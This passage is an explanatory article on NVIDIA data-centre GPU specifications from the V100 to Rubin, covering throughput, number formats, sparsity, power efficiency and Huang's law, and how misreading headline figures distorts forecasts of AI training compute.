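# Scaling trends in NVIDIA data-centre GPUs from V100 to B100 and their use in forecasting

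## What do a GPU's headline figures measure?

A data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit) is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. GPUs were first designed for computer graphics, but NVIDIA, the American company that dominates the market, now builds versions for the servers that train and run AI models. For each new GPU, NVIDIA publishes a short list of specifications: how many calculations it can perform per second, how much memory it has, how fast it moves data and how much power it draws. Most of these have risen steeply. The V100 of 2017 could perform at most 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the Rubin GPU of 2026 can perform 4,000 trillion.

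Forecasters of AI progress use this rise to estimate how much computation future training runs will have. A run's total is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, the share of that peak used for useful work (utilisation), and the length of the run. Errors in the peak speed therefore carry over into the estimate, and NVIDIA has changed what it counts towards that speed several times since 2017.

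### Throughput, precision and sparsity

A neural network stores what it has learned in matrices, which are large grids of numbers. To train it, a computer multiplies these matrices by the incoming data, compares the output with the desired one, and multiplies matrices again to work out how each number should change. Nearly all of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows each takes about 2n³ floating-point operations (FLOP), where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. For n = 8,192, that is 1.1 trillion FLOP. An H100, NVIDIA's GPU of 2022, has a peak of 989 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second), so it would need at least 1.1 milliseconds for this multiplication.

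Peak throughput is calculated by multiplying the number of processing blocks on the chip by the operations each block can finish per clock tick and the number of ticks per second. *Vera Rubin*, an analysis by Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 224 blocks for the Rubin GPU, 32,768 multiply-and-add steps per block per tick on 4-bit numbers, and a clock of 2.38 GHz. Each step counts as two operations, so the product is 224 × 32,768 × 2 × 2.38 billion, or 35 PFLOP/s (a PFLOP/s is 1,000 TFLOP/s), which matches the figure NVIDIA publishes. The calculation assumes that every multiplier is busy at every tick, which no training run achieves.

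The headline figure also covers only the chip's Tensor Cores, which multiply small matrices in a single instruction and have been in NVIDIA's GPUs since the V100. The V100's datasheet (NVIDIA, 2019) lists 125 TFLOP/s for the Tensor Cores and 15.7 TFLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Work that Tensor Cores cannot do can therefore slow a program down. *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) gives the example of attention, the step in which a language model relates the words of a text to one another. Attention needs exponentials as well as matrix products, and a separate, slower unit computes the exponentials. On GPUs of the H100's generation, the exponentials take as many clock cycles as the matrix products when the numbers are 8-bit, so attention takes twice as long as the peak figure suggests unless programmers overlap the two.

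Precision is the number format of a calculation. FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits for each number, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Halving the bits usually doubles the peak speed. The B200, a 2024 GPU, reaches 2,250 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, 4,500 at FP8 and 9,000 at FP4. Lower precision also saves memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 16 bits, more than one H100 can hold, and 70 GB at FP8. But the numbers are coarser, since four bits can distinguish only 16 values. NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, partly compensates by storing scaling factors alongside small groups of numbers. These factors also take up memory, so NVIDIA says the format uses up to about 3.5 times less memory than FP16, rather than four times less.

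Some headline figures assume sparsity. From the A100 (2020) onward, Tensor Cores can skip zeros if two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. The chip then finishes in half the time, and NVIDIA quotes the doubled rate. For the A100, NVIDIA lists both 312 TFLOP/s for ordinary (dense) matrices and 624 for sparse ones. To reach the higher figure, a developer has to force half of a model's weights to zero, which reduces accuracy. Patel, Xie and Nishball write that "no one uses" the feature, and Chu and colleagues call adoption minimal, especially in the smaller formats, so the dense figure is the relevant one for training.

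### Power, memory and links between GPUs

Thermal design power (TDP) is the rated power in watts that a chip's cooling and electricity supply must handle. An H100 has a TDP of up to 700 W, so one that runs at its limit for a day uses 16.8 kWh. The rating excludes the rest of the server. Eight B200s at 1,000 W each total 8 kW, but NVIDIA rates its eight-GPU DGX B200 server at about 14.3 kW.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacks of memory chips beside the processor in the same package. Its capacity determines how much of a model fits on one GPU, and its bandwidth determines how fast the processor can access it. At its rated 3.35 TB/s, an H100 can read all 80 GB of its memory in 24 milliseconds.

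NVLink is NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. A group of GPUs that can all reach one another over NVLink is called an NVLink domain, and it contains eight GPUs in a typical server and 72 in NVIDIA's recent racks. NVIDIA quotes NVLink bandwidth as the sum of both directions, but Patel and colleagues point out that the custom in networking is to quote only one. The H100's 900 GB/s is therefore 450 GB/s each way. At that rate, copying the full 80 GB of an H100's memory to a neighbouring GPU takes at least 0.18 seconds, more than seven times as long as reading it locally.

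### The generations and their specifications

NVIDIA names each architecture after a scientist. It introduced the Volta V100 in 2017 and the Ampere A100 in 2020. It announced the Hopper H100 at its GTC conference in March 2022 (Fudzilla, 2022), the Blackwell B100 and B200 at GTC in March 2024, and the Blackwell Ultra B300 in March 2025. NVIDIA also outlined Rubin in March 2025, but gave full details only at the CES trade show in January 2026. Rubin is now in full production.

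These are announcement years, and other lists differ. The hardware reseller Exxact (2025) dates the A100 to 2020 and the H100 to 2022, but dates the B200 to 2025, when most buyers could first get one. Moving the end of a seven-year series by one year noticeably changes the growth rate.

NVIDIA has sold most of these GPUs both as an SXM module, which sits on a shared board and connects to the other GPUs there by NVLink, and as a PCIe card, which fits an ordinary slot and runs at lower power. The table gives figures for the module. The card has the same name but is slower. The PCIe H100 has 2 TB/s of memory bandwidth, compared with 3.35 TB/s for the module, and about three-quarters of the module's throughput.

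| GPU (architecture, year) | Dense 16-bit throughput (TFLOP/s) | HBM capacity (GB) | HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | NVLink, both directions (GB/s) | TDP (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (Volta, 2017) | 125 | 16 or 32 | 0.9 | 300 | 300 |
| A100 80 GB (Ampere, 2020) | 312 | 80 | 2.04 | 600 | 400 |
| H100 (Hopper, 2022) | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 | 700 |
| B100 (Blackwell, 2024) | 1,750 | up to 192 | 8 | 1,800 | 700 |
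| B200 (Blackwell, 2024) | 2,250 | 180 | 8 | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| Rubin (2026) | 4,000 | 288 | 19.2 | 3,000 | up to 2,300 |

The rows for the V100, A100 and H100 come entirely from NVIDIA's datasheets. For the B200, NVIDIA publishes totals for a board of eight GPUs, including 36 PFLOP/s at 16 bits with sparsity. Dividing by eight for a single GPU, and by two to remove the sparsity speedup, gives 2,250 TFLOP/s. The comparison in AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* gives the same dense figure and is the source for the 1,000 W power figure.

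Rubin's throughput, memory and NVLink figures come from NVIDIA's current product page. An older NVIDIA page lists preliminary values of 22 TB/s for memory and 3.6 TB/s for NVLink. The product page doesn't list a TDP. Chu and colleagues put it at up to 2,300 W, with a second, software-selected profile of 1,800 W that NVIDIA considers more efficient. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* also gives 2.3 kW, up from 1.8 kW. Many Rubin GPUs will probably run below the maximum, because NVIDIA plans for 40,000 of them in a 100 MW site, which leaves 2,500 W for each GPU and its share of processors, switches, cooling and everything else.

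The table omits the H200 and B300 because they changed little of what it tracks. The H200 is an H100 with larger, faster memory (141 GB at 4.8 TB/s), and NVIDIA lists the same throughput and power for both. The B300 matches the B200 in 16-bit throughput, memory bandwidth and NVLink. It has more memory, up to 288 GB, and faster FP4 computation, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025), these gains require an extra 200 W.

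The throughput column uses 16-bit figures because 16-bit is the only one of these formats that all six GPUs support. The V100 and A100 have no FP8, and the H100 has no FP4. It was also still the usual format for training well into the period. Patel, Chu and Nishball (2024) observed in *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* that most customers of the smaller AI cloud companies trained in BF16, not FP8. But NVIDIA has lately put most of its effort into the smaller formats, so a 16-bit series understates what the newest chips offer to anyone who can use the smaller formats.

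### What the B100 was

The B100 is an odd endpoint for a trend because it was a stopgap. At launch, *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* (Patel, Xie and Tseng, 2024) described it as the version of Blackwell designed to reach the market quickly. It was air-cooled and drew 700 W, the same as an H100, so server makers could install it in existing H100 machines with almost no changes. The 1,000 W B200 required a redesigned server.

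The B100 and B200 are the same Blackwell design at different power limits. NVIDIA said at launch that Blackwell could run at anything from 700 W to 1,200 W, according to CRN's *Nvidia Reveals Next-Gen Blackwell GPUs, Promised To 'Unlock Breakthroughs' In GenAI*. The 1,200 W setting is for the GB200, a liquid-cooled product that joins two Blackwell GPUs to an NVIDIA CPU, where each GPU reaches 2,500 TFLOP/s. "Blackwell" can therefore mean 1,750, 2,250 or 2,500 TFLOP/s of dense 16-bit throughput, depending on the power and cooling available.

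NVIDIA no longer lists the B100 among its eight-GPU boards, and its specifications are now found mainly in copies, so the B100 row is the least certain of the six in the table. The reseller Exxact lists the eight-GPU B100 board at 56 PFLOP/s for FP8 with sparsity. Halving that for dense matrices, halving it again for 16-bit precision and dividing by eight GPUs gives the table's figure of 1,750 TFLOP/s per GPU.

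NVIDIA probably shipped few B100s, though the number is not publicly known. In August 2024, with packaging problems limiting the supply of Blackwell chips, Patel and colleagues reported that NVIDIA was putting nearly all its capacity into the GB200 racks and had in effect cancelled the B100 and B200 boards after low initial volumes. The report was wrong about the B200, which NVIDIA went on to sell widely, but its account of the B100 fits the other evidence. The market research firm TrendForce, as reported by Evertiq in 2024, called the B100 a transitional product that the B200 and GB200 would gradually replace. The B200 row is therefore a better guide to what buyers installed after the H100, while the B100 row is useful mainly because it holds power constant.

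### Three common misreadings

On its H100 product page, NVIDIA lists FP16 throughput as 1,979 teraFLOPS, with an asterisk. NVIDIA explains in the datasheet that this figure assumes sparsity and is half as large without it. A reader who misses the note and compares 1,979 with the A100's dense figure of 312 will conclude that the H100 is 6.3 times as fast, when the ratio of the dense figures is 3.2. The V100 has no sparse mode, so a series that uses the largest 16-bit figure from each datasheet includes a doubling between 2017 and 2020 that comes from sparsity and does not apply to ordinary matrix multiplication.

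Halving every figure would also introduce errors. NVIDIA already lists Rubin's 16-bit figure of 4,000 TFLOP/s as dense, so halving it would understate the chip's dense performance. In FP4, the sparse figure is no longer twice the dense one. An eight-GPU B300 board is listed at 144 PFLOP/s sparse and 108 dense. Rubin's 50 PFLOP/s for FP4 inference (running a finished model) depends on a new method that skips any zeros that occur in the data, and its dense figure is 35. Even specialists such as Patel, Xie and Nishball reported the 50 PFLOP/s as dense in March 2025, while NVIDIA's page now marks it as sparse.

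NVIDIA's advertised 7.5-fold speedup from the H100 to Blackwell Ultra compares two different number formats. Blackwell Ultra's 15 PFLOP/s is its FP4 speed, while the H100's figure of about 2 PFLOP/s is for dense FP8, because the H100 cannot calculate in FP4. When both chips use 16-bit formats, the B300 on an eight-GPU board is 2.3 times as fast as the H100.

The gap widens when number format and sparsity both change. Rubin's 50 PFLOP/s is about 51 times the H100's 989 TFLOP/s. Faster dense 16-bit arithmetic accounts for a factor of 4.0, the move from 16-bit numbers to FP4 on Rubin for 8.75, and skipping zeros for the remaining 1.4. The gain from FP4 is real for a job that tolerates 4-bit numbers, but it does not help a training run that has to stay at 16 bits. A forecaster who extrapolates the 51-fold rise is implicitly assuming that number formats can go on shrinking at the same pace.

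A headline figure may cover more than one GPU. NVIDIA sells Rubin in a "superchip", a module with two GPUs and one Vera processor. It lists figures for the rack, the superchip and the single GPU in adjacent columns, with 16-bit throughput of 288, 8 and 4 PFLOP/s respectively. Comparing the superchip with a single B200 makes Rubin look 3.6 times as fast, but the correct ratio per GPU is 1.8.

In March 2025, NVIDIA began to count each die (piece of silicon) as a GPU. Each Rubin package contains two large dies, so the 72-package rack became the "NVL144". According to Chu and colleagues, NVIDIA went back to counting packages in late December, just before CES, so "one Rubin GPU" in an article from 2025 may mean half of what it means now. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, NVIDIA gave Rubin's headline specifications for an entire 100 MW data centre, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA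 Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The product page lists the matching 16-bit total as 160,000 PFLOP/s across 40,000 GPUs, or the same 4 PFLOP/s each.

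## How much has peak compute grown, and why?

Peak dense 16-bit throughput rose by a factor of 2.5 from the V100 to the A100, 3.2 from the A100 to the H100, and 1.8 from the H100 to the B100, for a total factor of 14 in seven years. With the B200 instead of the B100, the last factor is 2.3 and the total is 18. Rubin's peak is 1.8 times the B200's.

Until 2022, peak compute grew because NVIDIA fitted more multipliers onto a chip of nearly constant size. The growth in 2024 came from doubling the silicon in each GPU. NVIDIA's advertised gains are much larger than these multiples, mostly because the company moved its headline figures to smaller number formats.

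### Units, operations and clock

NVIDIA (2017) published the figures needed to calculate the V100's peak compute. The chip has 80 processing blocks, called streaming multiprocessors, each with eight Tensor Cores, for a total of 640. In one clock tick, a Tensor Core multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and adds a third matrix to the result. Each of the 16 entries in the result needs four multiply-and-add steps, so a Tensor Core performs 64 steps, or 128 operations, per tick. At a clock speed of 1.53 GHz, the peak is 640 × 128 × 1.53 billion operations per second, or about 125 TFLOP/s.

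The same calculation works for the A100. It has 108 SMs with four Tensor Cores each, and each Tensor Core performs 256 multiply-and-add steps per tick (NVIDIA, 2020). At the 1.41 GHz clock reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers*, that gives 312 TFLOP/s. The H100 has 132 SMs, each of which does twice as much per tick as an A100 SM (NVIDIA, 2022), so its 989 TFLOP/s implies a clock of about 1.83 GHz.

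Dividing one chip's numbers by another's splits each generation's gain into three factors.

| Step | SMs | Operations per SM per tick | Clock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100 | × 1.35 | × 2 | × 0.92 | × 2.5 |
| A100 to H100 | × 1.22 | × 2 | × 1.30 | × 3.2 |
| V100 to H100 | × 1.65 | × 4 | × 1.20 | × 7.9 |

More arithmetic per SM contributed by far the most. Clock speed added only 20% in five years, and it fell in 2020, when some observers had expected the A100's generation to reach 2.0 or even 2.5 GHz. Rubin's clock, at 2.38 GHz, is 56% faster than that of the V100 nine years earlier. NVIDIA has raised clocks sparingly because higher clocks use more power. These figures are "boost" clocks, which a chip can hold only for a limited time under heavy load, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*

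The number of active SMs on a GPU depends partly on manufacturing defects. A large chip nearly always has some, so NVIDIA designs in spare SMs and switches off the faulty ones. The A100 uses 108 of the 128 SMs on its die, and the H100 uses 132 of 144. The full design grew by only 12.5%, and the rest of the 22% increase in active SMs came from switching off fewer of them.

### Why larger matrix instructions help

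Before a GPU can calculate anything, it uses energy to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers to work on. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a talk at the Hot Chips conference, NVIDIA's chief scientist Bill Dally (2023) puts this overhead at 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction, using figures for an old 45 nm manufacturing process. A single 16-bit multiply-and-add takes only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is 20 times the energy of the arithmetic. A matrix instruction of the kind NVIDIA introduced with the V100 does 110 picojoules of arithmetic for the same overhead, so the overhead is about a fifth of the total.

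Larger matrices also let the chip reuse each number it loads more times. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiply-and-add steps but only 2n² input numbers, so the chip uses each input n times, or four times for 4 × 4 matrices and eight times for 8 × 8. NVIDIA could therefore add multipliers without widening the data paths that feed them by the same proportion. NVIDIA says the H100's Tensor Cores also use up to 30% less power to deliver these inputs.

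The biggest single gain from matrix instructions came just before the period in the table. The P100 of 2016 had no Tensor Cores and reached about 21 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. A year later, the V100, which had them, was six times as fast with the same 300 W power rating. A trend includes this jump if it starts with the P100 but not if it starts with the V100.

NVIDIA can't repeat a jump of that kind because, once overhead is down to a fifth of the energy, removing all of it would save only that fifth. Tensor Cores can still grow, but that depends mainly on having more transistors (the tiny switches that make up a chip's circuits) to build multipliers from.

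### More transistors, then more silicon

TSMC, which makes NVIDIA's chips, regularly introduces new manufacturing processes, or nodes, that fit more transistors into the same area. The table compares NVIDIA's transistor counts with dense 16-bit throughput. The Blackwell figures for area and transistors come from *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), another SemiAnalysis study.

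| GPU | TSMC process | Silicon area (mm²) | Transistors (billions) | Dense 16-bit TFLOP/s per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 12 nm | 815 | 21.1 | 5.9 |
| A100 | 7 nm | 826 | 54.2 | 5.8 |
| H100 | 4N (5 nm class) | 814 | 80 | 12.4 |
| B100 | 4NP | about 1,600 | 208 | 8.4 |
| B200 | 4NP | about 1,600 | 208 | 10.8 |

From the V100 to the A100, the number of transistors rose by a factor of 2.6 and throughput by a factor of 2.5. The new manufacturing process can account for practically the whole gain, since throughput per transistor did not increase. The H100 has only 1.5 times as many transistors as the A100 but 3.2 times the throughput. Its clock speed is 1.3 times as high, and it performs about 1.7 times as many 16-bit operations per transistor in each clock cycle. NVIDIA doesn't publish how it divides a chip's transistors among its parts, but the Tensor Cores must have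 either received a larger share of them or become more compact.

The area column hardly changes until Blackwell because the V100 was already about as large as a chip could be. A lithography machine prints circuits onto a silicon wafer by projecting light through a patterned mask, called a reticle, and can expose only a limited area at once. NVIDIA described the V100's 815 mm² die as the largest physically possible at launch, according to PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Announces Tesla V100 with Volta GPU at GTC 2017* (2017). The V100 gained about a third from size alone over the 610 mm² P100, but the A100 and H100 gained nothing from size.

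Blackwell gets around the limit on die size by putting two dies in one package. In a later talk, *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) described the B200 as two maximum-size dies that operate as one GPU, joined by a 10 TB/s link. The link is faster than the GPU's own memory (8 TB/s) and over five times as fast as NVLink, so programmers can treat the pair as a single chip. Earlier NVIDIA products such as the K80 also had two dies on one board, but Del Sozzo and colleagues note that those dies communicated through a relatively slow switch on the board.

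NVIDIA needed the second die because it had no new node. Patel and Nishball write that Blackwell got only a 6% shrink of the H100's process, along with some joint tuning of design and process. They find that the B100 has 77% more FLOP/s than the H100 from about 100% more silicon, or roughly 12% less per unit of area. They attribute this to the low clock NVIDIA chose to keep the B100 within the 700 W limit of existing servers. The B200 runs the same silicon faster and delivers 14% more per unit of area than the H100, which they call "hardly what one would expect from a brand-new architecture". Even the GB200 version, at 2,500 TFLOP/s, gains only about 26%.

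These comparisons slightly understate Blackwell's improvement, because some of its transistors are used for 4-bit arithmetic, which a 16-bit figure doesn't measure. If each chip uses its smallest format, the B200 is about 4.5 times as fast as the H100. But that is a factor of 2 from silicon area, 2 from the step from FP8 to FP4, and the same 1.14 from everything else.

A node shrink fits more transistors into each square millimetre, whereas adding a second die means NVIDIA has to pay TSMC for twice the area. Blackwell looks like a normal generation when measured per GPU, but each of the B200's two dies reaches 1,125 TFLOP/s, barely more than an H100. NVIDIA itself briefly counted dies instead of GPUs in 2025. Rubin's gain of 1.8 times over the B200 is more impressive per die, because Rubin also has two large dies.

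### Number formats

Halving the number of bits in each number usually doubles throughput. The wires and registers that feed a Tensor Core can deliver twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit ones in the same time, and the multipliers shrink by more than half. In Dally's figures for a 45 nm process, a 32-bit floating-point multiplier takes up 7,700 square micrometres and a 16-bit one 1,640. A designer can therefore double the number of multipliers at each halving and still use less area.

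Each of the last three architectures in the table below introduced a smaller number format or devoted more of the chip to the smallest one. Headline peak-compute figures therefore rise much faster than peak compute in any one format.

| GPU | Dense 16-bit (TFLOP/s) | Smallest floating-point format on the Tensor Cores | Dense throughput in that format (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | FP16 | 125 |
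| A100 | 312 | FP16 or BF16 | 312 |
| H100 | 989 | FP8 | 1,979 |
| B200 | 2,250 | FP4 | 9,000 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | FP4 | 35,000 |

From the V100 to Rubin, 16-bit throughput rose 32-fold and throughput in the smallest format rose 280-fold. All figures are for dense computation, so sparsity does not contribute to the gap.

NVIDIA described the H100 as having about six times the peak throughput of the A100, but part of that gain comes from a change in number format. The company multiplied 1.22 for the additional SMs by 2 for faster SMs, about 1.3 for a higher clock speed and another 2 for FP8. Without the FP8 factor, the gain is 3.2 times, as in the like-for-like comparison.

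Up to the B200, the speed ratios between formats were fixed, with FP4 exactly four times as fast as 16-bit. Since then NVIDIA has favoured FP4. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the B300 is about 3.1 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, instead of the usual 2 times. Rubin departs further from the old ratios, with NVFP4 8.75 times as fast as BF16. Compared with the B200, Rubin is 3.9 times as fast in FP4 but only 1.8 times as fast in BF16, so buyers of the same chip can see very different generational gains depending on the format they use.

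NVIDIA has made room for the small formats partly by cutting hardware for large ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that NVIDIA's throughput for 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations often need, peaked with the H100 in 2022 and then declined. They argue that cutting 64-bit hardware frees transistors for the Tensor Cores, because the different units share limited chip space. This source of growth is limited too, because the B300 has very little 64-bit hardware left to cut.

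### Huang's law

The best-known claim about GPU progress, Huang's law, combines all of these gains. *IEEE Spectrum* named it after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a *Wall Street Journal* column made the name popular, according to the NVIDIA blog post *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023). The law has no fixed formula, but the usual version is that the AI performance of a single GPU rises about a thousandfold in a decade or less. That is far faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

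Dally gave the most detailed account in his 2023 talk. His chart of single-chip inference performance runs from 3.94 trillion operations per second for the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion for the H100. He split the gain into four factors.

| Source of gain | Factor | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 32-bit numbers gave way to 16-bit and then 8-bit ones |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | Single operations gave way to short products and then whole matrices |
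| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 28 nm to 5 nm |
| Sparsity | 2 | The chip skips two of every four values |

The factors multiply to exactly 1,000, or about 500 without the little-used sparsity feature.

Dally's factor of 16 for number formats is larger than the usual rule suggests. That rule gives a factor of 2 each time the number of bits is halved, so going from 32 bits to 8 would give a factor of 4. Dally's figure is closer to the energy saved in the arithmetic itself. In his table of energy use, multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules and multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2, a ratio of about 16.

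Transistor counts suggest that NVIDIA's progress still depends a lot on shrinking transistors, although Merritt presents the surprisingly small process factor as evidence that it no longer does. The K40, from the same generation as the K20X, had 7.1 billion transistors. The H100 has 80 billion, or 11 times as many, on a die about one and a half times as large. Larger matrix instructions would have been of little use without those transistors to build the multipliers. Dally's other categories describe what NVIDIA did with the transistors, so TSMC deserves equal credit for part of the growth he attributes to instructions and formats. His breakdown is a fair list of what changed, but it can't show how much growth would remain if process improvements stopped.

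In November 2024 Dally extended the chart to the B200, at 20,000 trillion operations per second, which brought the total increase to about 5,000-fold in 12 years. He raised the factor for number format from 16 to 32 and the factor for process from 2.5 to 3, and added a factor of 2 for die size. These changes multiply to 4.8, close to the fivefold rise from the H100 in his chart. Removing the doubling from FP4 leaves 2.4, close to the measured 2.3-fold rise in dense 16-bit throughput. Dally's accounting and the like-for-like series therefore differ on Blackwell only because his includes the change in number format.

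### Should formats count?

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT FutureTech object to Huang's law as a measure of progress. They collected specifications for 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted a separate trend for each precision. The fastest growth they found was 73% a year, for 16-bit throughput with sparsity. They compare these trends with a chart that Huang presented in 2024, which shows a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 TFLOP/s on the P100 to 20,000 on Blackwell, or 138% a year.

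Huang's thousandfold gain compares the P100's FP16 throughput with Blackwell's sparse FP4 throughput. Moving from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of 4 and sparsity for a factor of 2. The remaining factor of about 130 is growth in dense 16-bit throughput, including a factor of 6.6 in a single year from the V100's Tensor Cores. Throughput at constant precision therefore grew about 20 times from 2017 to 2024, even with Blackwell at its fastest setting.

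The MIT group objects that a 4-bit operation does less than a 16-bit one, so putting both in one series compares unlike things. It also argues that mixing formats is a bigger problem for forecasting than for describing past growth, because formats can't keep shrinking. This is hard to dispute, since only two halvings remain between 4 bits and 1, and a 2-bit number can take just four values. If each halving doubled throughput, the two together would multiply it by 4, about as much as NVIDIA gained from smaller formats between the A100 and the B200.

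Dally is more optimistic and expects better number representations to help. According to his slides, rounding to evenly spaced 4-bit integers can change a value by as much as 33%, while a 4-bit logarithmic scale cuts the worst case to 9%. Such improvements could let developers use 4-bit numbers for work that now needs 8 bits, but they don't remove the lower limit on the number of bits.

But ignoring new formats would also have produced bad forecasts. Sixteen-bit arithmetic was once the new, smaller format, and as late as 2020 NVIDIA described 32-bit arithmetic without Tensor Cores as the default for AI training. A forecaster in 2017 who counted only that default would have missed the eightfold advantage that the V100's 16-bit Tensor Cores already offered.

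The MIT group's 16-bit trend includes a one-time gain from the arrival of 16-bit hardware. GPUs before 2016 had no such hardware, so the group uses their 32-bit speed as the starting point. Its defence is reasonable, since those chips did run 16-bit work at that speed. The group also leaves out FP8 and FP4 because their speeds are normally a fixed multiple of the 16-bit speed. The B300 broke that pattern, as the group acknowledges, and Rubin breaks it by a wider margin. A 16-bit trend now understates what NVIDIA is adding to its chips, because the company is devoting much of the new hardware to other formats.

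A forecast of training depends on which format training runs actually use and how much of their work they do in it. Suppose a developer can move 80% of a run's arithmetic from 16 bits to FP8, which is twice as fast, and the rest has to stay at 16 bits. The run then takes 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6 of the original time, so it speeds up about 1.7 times rather than 2. How well FP8 and FP4 training work in practice is a separate question, covered in the later discussion of utilisation.

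It is safest to estimate hardware growth in a fixed number format and add each change of format once, when developers adopt it for training. For example, a developer who moves from 16-bit training on H100s to FP8 on B200s gets 4.5 times the peak throughput per GPU, a factor of about 2.3 from the new hardware and 2 from the format. Moving on to FP4 on Rubin would multiply the peak by another 7.8, while 16-bit throughput would grow by a factor of only 1.8. Most of that gain depends on whether the developer can train with 4-bit numbers.

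## How much more computation does each watt buy?

A data centre can run only as many GPUs as its electricity supply allows. Where power is scarce, the size of a training cluster depends more on computation per watt than on the speed of one chip.

The simplest measure is each GPU's peak dense 16-bit throughput divided by its TDP. Since a watt is one joule per second, the result is also the number of operations per joule, and its inverse is the energy used for each operation.

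| GPU | TDP (W) | Dense 16-bit TFLOP/s per watt | Energy per operation (picojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 300 | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| A100 | 400 | 0.78 | 1.3 |
| H100 | 700 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| B100 | 700 | 2.50 | 0.40 |
| B200 | 1,000 | 2.25 | 0.44 |
| Rubin | 2,300 (reported) | 1.74 | 0.58 |

Peak compute rose 14-fold from the V100 to the B100 because efficiency rose 6-fold and power rose 2.3-fold. At the V100's 300 W limit, a GPU as efficient as the B100 would reach 750 TFLOP/s instead of 1,750.

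Higher power contributed more to performance gains in some generations than in others. From the V100 to the A100, efficiency rose by a factor of 1.9 and power by a factor of 1.3. From the A100 to the H100, both rose by a factor of about 1.8. The B100 was 1.8 times as efficient as the H100 and used no more power, while the B200 was 1.6 times as efficient as the H100 and used 1.4 times the power.

### Why voltage matters

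A chip uses most of its energy to charge and discharge its transistors and the wires between them. Each cycle turns about CV² of energy into heat, where C is the capacitance (how much charge the part holds per volt) and V is the supply voltage. Halving the voltage would therefore cut this energy to a quarter.

For decades, chipmakers lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistors. This practice is called Dennard scaling after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, who described it with colleagues in 1974. If every dimension and the voltage shrink to 70% of their old values, capacitance falls to 70% and the square of the voltage to 49%, so each switch takes 34% as much energy. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, and each can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Heat per square millimetre hardly changes, because 2 × 0.34 × 1.4 is about 1.

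Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s, when chipmakers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and at room temperature even an ideal one needs 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold. A lower voltage therefore means either more leakage or a weaker current when the transistor is on. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an estimate that practical chips need at least 0.5 V: 0.2 V to keep leakage acceptable and 0.3 V to deliver enough current. Chips now run at roughly 0.7 V. The industry roadmap used in the paper projects 0.6 V, which would save only another 27% of switching energy.

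At constant voltage, the same shrink to 70% cuts the energy per switch by only 30%, while the number of transistors in the same area still doubles, so each square millimetre produces more heat. The V100 and H100 have almost the same silicon area, but the H100's rated power per square millimetre is 2.3 times as high.

*It's Getting Hot In Here*, an even more pessimistic TechInsights editorial from the time of the H100's launch, argued that most or all of the 20–30% power saving foundries claim for each new process disappears in a typical processor, because narrower wires have more resistance. The efficiency of NVIDIA's GPUs improved more than this suggests, partly because the company also redesigned its Tensor Cores to do more arithmetic for each number they load.

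That kind of reuse matters because moving data takes more energy than calculating with it. In the rough figures that Ho and colleagues compiled for modern chips, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, sending one bit across the chip takes 0.6, and reading one bit from memory takes about 5. Reading a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes about as much energy as 530 operations. An H100 reading at its full 3.35 TB/s would spend about 134 W on memory access, almost a fifth of its TDP. Shrinking transistors does little to reduce the energy that wires use, because wire capacitance per centimetre stayed about the same in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022.

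Google's AI chips, called TPUs, also became much more efficient without Dennard scaling. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, report that performance per watt rose about 30-fold between 2017 and 2025. That figure compares 16-bit arithmetic on the oldest chip with 8-bit arithmetic on the newest. At constant precision the gain is about 15-fold, still well above the 5.4-fold gain from the V100 to the B200. Google probably had more room to improve, since the TPU v2 reached only 46 TFLOP/s in the year that the V100 reached 125. Most of the TPU gain came in a single step, from the TPU v5p of 2023 to Ironwood in 2025.

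### The same chip at 700 W and 1,000 W

The B100 and B200 show how much a chip's efficiency depends on its clock and voltage. A higher clock gives each transistor less time to switch, so the chip needs a higher voltage, and its power use rises faster than its speed.

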